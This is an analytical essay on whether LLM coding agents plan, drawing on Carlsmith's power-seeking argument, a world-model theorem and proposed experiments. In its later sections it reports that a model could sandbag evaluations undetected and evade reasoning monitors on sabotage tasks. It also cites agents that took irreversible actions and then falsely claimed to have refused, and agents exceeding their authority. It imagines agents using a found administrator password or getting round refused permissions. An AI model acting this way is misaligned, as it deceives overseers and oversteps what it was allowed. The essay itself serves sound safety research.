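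Search at evaluation added little to MuZero's performance on its own Sokoban levels. The gain from search probably depends heavily on how difficult the levels are. An agent may plan well enough for ordinary levels and still miss solutions that a ten-hour search can find.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would test cases where the explanations predict different results. The table compares an agent that plans in its written reasoning, one that plans in its hidden states, one that follows learned habits and one that relies on trial and error. Real agents may combine all four.

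| Test | Written plan | Hidden plan | Habit | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect evaluator and varied candidates | Small gain | Small gain | Small gain on familiar tasks, larger on new ones | Large gain where mistakes are costly |
| New irreversible trap with late feedback | Avoids it | Avoids it | Falls in, or avoids harmless cases too | Falls in |
| Removing text about later steps | Starts to fall in | Still avoids it | No change | No change |
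| Changing the hidden state for a later step | Little change if the text stays the same | First action changes to fit | No change | No change |

Researchers can build a near-perfect evaluator for an experiment, even though no agent could use it on a new bug. At one step of the `kernS` run, they would save the sandbox and collect four different edits, some of them from another model. They would then let the agent continue 100 times from each edit and grade every final patch with the hidden tests. The share of patches that pass estimates the edit's value, with a standard error of at most five percentage points.

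This takes 400 continuations per decision, so it is practical only for a sample of steps. To avoid overrating the edit with the highest estimate, researchers can use half the continuations to pick the best edit and the other half to measure its value.

If another edit is much better than the agent's own choice, a good search could have found it. If all four edits lead to success equally often, the choice at that step didn't matter and shouldn't count as evidence of planning. If the edits' success rates differ and the agent usually picks the best one, its good choices could come from foresight or habit.

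Suppose an agent has to move customer records to a new database layout. Deleting an old column makes the next few steps easier, but the task ends with a report that needs that column, and there is no backup to restore it from. The agent can read the files that describe the report from the start. In a paired version of the task, the report doesn't use the column, so deleting it is the right choice.

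A planning agent should keep the column in the first version and delete it in the second. A habitually cautious agent would keep it in both, and one that relies on trial and error would delete it in both. The tasks need to be unlike common training examples, or an agent could pass by habit. A search that can simulate the later steps should help the trial-and-error agent a lot here, so a small gain would be evidence of foresight. Forcing the first action, as Wang and colleagues did, would check that this decision determines the result.

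Some existing tests have part of this design. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses 263 paired tasks in 42 sandboxed environments to test whether agents refrain from acting when they should. It distinguishes tools that only read, tools that check whether an action is allowed, and tools that change something. Some agents took an irreversible action and only afterwards claimed to have refused. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, agents could have inspected the state first but instead committed to potentially dangerous or impossible actions.

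These failures are evidence against reliable foresight in the agents tested, though an agent might also skip a check to finish quickly. Neither result measures how much explicit search would have helped.

Researchers could run the database task with the model's full reasoning, with the sentences about later steps removed, and with an equal amount of other text removed. If the agent deletes the column only when it loses the sentences about later steps, its foresight depended on them. However, a model that normally reasons at length may do worse at everything when part of its reasoning is removed. Researchers can detect this with the paired, harmless version of the task, because the model would fail that too.

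In the four-in-a-row study, removing the deeper lines of play rarely changed the move. A similar result here would be evidence that the agent does not rely on a written plan, but it would not show whether the agent relied on its hidden states or on habit.

With an open-weight model, researchers could record the hidden states as the model reads the description of the report, then copy them from the version of the task where the report doesn't need the column into the version where it does. If the model had planned to keep the column because the report needs it, it should now delete the column. Researchers would have to copy the states before the model writes anything about the report, because that text could preserve the original plan. As a control, they could copy hidden states from an unrelated task to check whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

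If the agent's decision switched, that would be strong evidence that information about a later step controls the current one, which the probes of coding agents could not show. The result would be harder to interpret if the decision stayed the same, because the model may store the same information at several places in the text and the researchers may have changed only one.

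## What does the answer change for arguments about power-seeking AI?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examines the argument that advanced AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. The argument covers only systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking. They make and carry out plans. They also have strategic awareness, meaning the models they use for planning represent the effects of gaining power over people. If such a system has flawed objectives, Carlsmith expects it to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any objective. He initially put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

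Whether coding agents plan therefore bears on one of three conditions, and how much it matters depends on what counts as planning.

### What Carlsmith means by planning

Carlsmith uses "agentic planning" to mean making and carrying out plans, based on models of the world, to achieve objectives. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. We usually think of such a person as using a model of how actions lead to outcomes and choosing actions whose outcomes score well by some criteria.

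Carlsmith doesn't require a system to use any particular algorithm. People dispute whether human brains work this way, and he avoids the dispute by asking only that a system do something "close enough" to justify the same predictions about its behaviour. The system doesn't need an explicit list of objectives, and it may plan only some of the time. It can consist entirely of simple rules, since all complex thinking is made of many simple steps.

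But impressive behaviour alone isn't enough for Carlsmith to call a system a planner. He counts AlphaGo and MuZero as planners but leaves open whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, is one. AlphaStar carries out complex, flexible strategies over long games, but he hesitates because he doesn't know whether it does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions.

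In a 2025 essay on the conditions for power-seeking, Carlsmith more explicitly requires a planning process. A system must be able to search over plans, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from that search. A language model may write a decent business plan on request, but it doesn't choose its words by predicting their effects and comparing them. Carlsmith leaves open how the planning process works and where it takes place.

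### Can a model and its harness plan together?

The argument can apply to a model and its harness together. In the 2021 report, Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with four separate systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and the last divides a plan into tasks. The combination plans to raise the company's earnings, though none of the four systems has that goal by itself. The 2025 essay likewise applies the argument to the whole agent when its parts are modular.

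A coding agent with outer search can have the same structure. For the `kernS` bug, a language model might propose three edits, a world model might predict the output of each, and an evaluator might pick one for the harness to carry out. The whole system could count as a planner even if the language model had no foresight. A harness that only picks the best of eight finished patches contributes much less, because it adds selection but no lookahead.

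Planning of this kind doesn't guarantee strategic awareness. AlphaGo lacks it because it models only the Go board, and a search over edits to SymPy is almost as narrow. But the language model used in that search encodes far more information about the world. Carlsmith thinks that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system from learning about its strategic situation.

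### Two readings of the condition

The "close enough" standard has two possible readings. On a functional reading, a system plans if treating it as a planner reliably predicts what it will do, including in new situations. On a structural reading, it must also represent possible futures and use them to choose its actions.

| Agent | Functional reading | Structural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Outer program searches over predicted results | Plans | Plans |
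| Written reasoning compares futures and guides the action | Plans | Plans |
| Hidden states represent later steps and guide the action | Plans | Plans |
| Habits that also work in new situations | Plans | Doesn't plan |
| Habits that fail in new situations | Doesn't plan | Doesn't plan |

Where the planning happens makes no difference on either reading. The two readings disagree only about an agent whose habits work well even in situations it has never faced.

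The functional reading fits the purpose of the condition, which is to support a prediction. Carlsmith expects a system to seek power if power would promote its objectives and its models put it in a position to notice this. If a coding agent takes over other people's servers whenever its tests run slowly, the owners lose their servers whether the agent planned this or acted from habit. Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention planning. Suppose a system promotes an outcome in many complex circumstances, and this behaviour should carry over to a new one. If gaining power would promote the outcome there, we should expect the system to gain power.

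The structural reading is more plausible as an explanation of why the behaviour should carry over to new situations. Suppose the agent finds an administrator's password in a log file while fixing `kernS`. A planner could work out that the password gives access to faster machines, even if nothing similar had happened in training. An agent that runs on habit would use the password only if its training had rewarded something it treats as similar. Carlsmith acknowledges that the version of the argument without planning depends heavily on the behaviour carrying over, and is weaker if developers have trained the system to reach its goals without visible power-seeking.

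Habits can carry over in harmful ways too. If training rewards an agent for getting past error messages, it may treat a refused permission as one more error to get past. Under the structural reading, Carlsmith's argument doesn't apply to such an agent, but that doesn't show that the agent is safe.

### A proof that general agents contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified setting, that an agent that can handle enough different goals must contain a model of how its environment works. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between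 several such sequences.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent. For every goal with up to *n* subgoals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with up to 11 subgoals and 0.07 for goals with up to 101. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if its goals have enough subgoals.

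In the proof, these probabilities are inferred from the agent's choice between two goals. Suppose an unreliable test passes 30% of the time, and the agent will run it ten times. It can aim for at most *r* passes or for more than *r*. When *r* is 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance of success. When *r* is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when *r* reaches 3, and an observer who sees the switch can infer that the pass rate is between about 26% and 36%. More runs would narrow the range.

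The result does not apply to myopic agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after their next action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would make the same choice whether that action worked 51% or 99% of the time, so its choices don't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of that probability from the policy of an optimal myopic agent.

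Fixing a bug isn't myopic in this sense, since the agent has to find the fault, edit the code and test it, in that order. But the theorem doesn't apply directly to coding agents, because they see only part of their environment and some of their actions, such as deleting a database with no backup, make earlier states unreachable. The proof also assumes competence at a particular set of goals, and a resolve rate measures success at only one kind. These assumptions may be stricter than necessary. In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a model with low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals.

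The theorem supports the functional reading, because it suggests that habits broad enough to work for many goals contain the information needed to simulate their results. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. An enormous table that lists the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, yet looking up an entry involves no comparison of futures. Someone who holds the structural reading can therefore accept the proof and still deny that such an agent plans.

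### How location affects oversight

An outer search program is the easiest kind of planner to supervise. Engineers can log every candidate and score, have a person approve certain actions, or delete a branch before the agent acts on it. For example, the harness could reject any action that uses a password the task didn't supply. Carlsmith notes that if developers could filter which plans a system considers, they might be able to remove the dangerous ones. But the search tree doesn't show why the model proposed its candidates, or why a neural network gave one of them a high score. The model could also be planning beyond the steps in the tree.

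People can also read a model's written reasoning, but it helps them only if it reflects what drives the model's actions. In the four-in-a-row experiments, models often wrote out lines of play that had little effect on their moves. A model may also leave out the reasoning a supervisor most needs to see.

Recent evidence suggests that this second problem is growing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do worse on evaluations without being detected, and OpenAI's internal monitors sometimes failed to catch it carrying out sabotage tasks.

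These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it tends to do so without being told. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion may work mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on written reasoning, however, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

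Forkast, a trade outlet, attributes the change partly to "recurrent depth", a design in which a network does more of its computation internally before it writes anything. OpenAI doesn't mention this in its overview, so the explanation is uncertain. If it is right, some of the reasoning a supervisor could once read now happens in hidden states.

Planning in hidden states is the hardest to supervise because nobody can read it without interpretability tools. Silva and colleagues trained probes on coding agents, but the probes only weakly predicted whether the code would be correct 25 steps later, and they weren't designed to detect objectives. Supervisors would need to know what result the agent is working towards, and whether changing the agent's internal representation of that result changes its actions.

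The method of Richens and colleagues needs only the agent's choices, not its hidden states, so outsiders could use it to study a model whose weights are private. It recovers what the agent's policy encodes about its environment, but researchers must already know which goal the agent is pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning works the other way, inferring the goal from behaviour, but researchers must know how the environment works. Neither method solves the problem of an agent that pretends to accept the goal it receives.

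### Skill at fixing bugs and long-term objectives

An agent can plan a repair many steps ahead without having any goals that extend beyond passing the tests. Power is useful to an agent only if its goals extend far enough into the future for it to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, where breaking into extra computers might help in principle but would take too long. In earlier notes, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he calls the assumption of a long time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future.

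We can't infer an agent's time horizon from its resolve rate. An agent that wants only to pass the hidden tests could submit the same patch as one that wants to look trustworthy so that it gains influence later. A high resolve rate is also weak evidence of planning. Carlsmith considers planning especially useful in new environments that offer few chances for trial and error, and most bug fixes offer many. He also warns against assuming that an AI needs a certain ability for a task because humans use it, and gives writing complex code as an example. Small gains from explicit search don't establish whether an agent plans internally, since habits or trial and error can produce them too.

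Short-term objectives do not guarantee safety. A very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time. Carlsmith also expects reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps to produce longer-term objectives by default. Companies want agents that can complete week-long coding projects, which would give the agents more time to benefit from extra resources.

More capable models don't always exceed their authority more often. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra, the more capable model, did so in none. This is one test by the developer, so it doesn't show that Astra stays within its limits elsewhere. Sol's result isn't evidence of a long-term objective either, because an agent may exceed its authority just to finish its current task.
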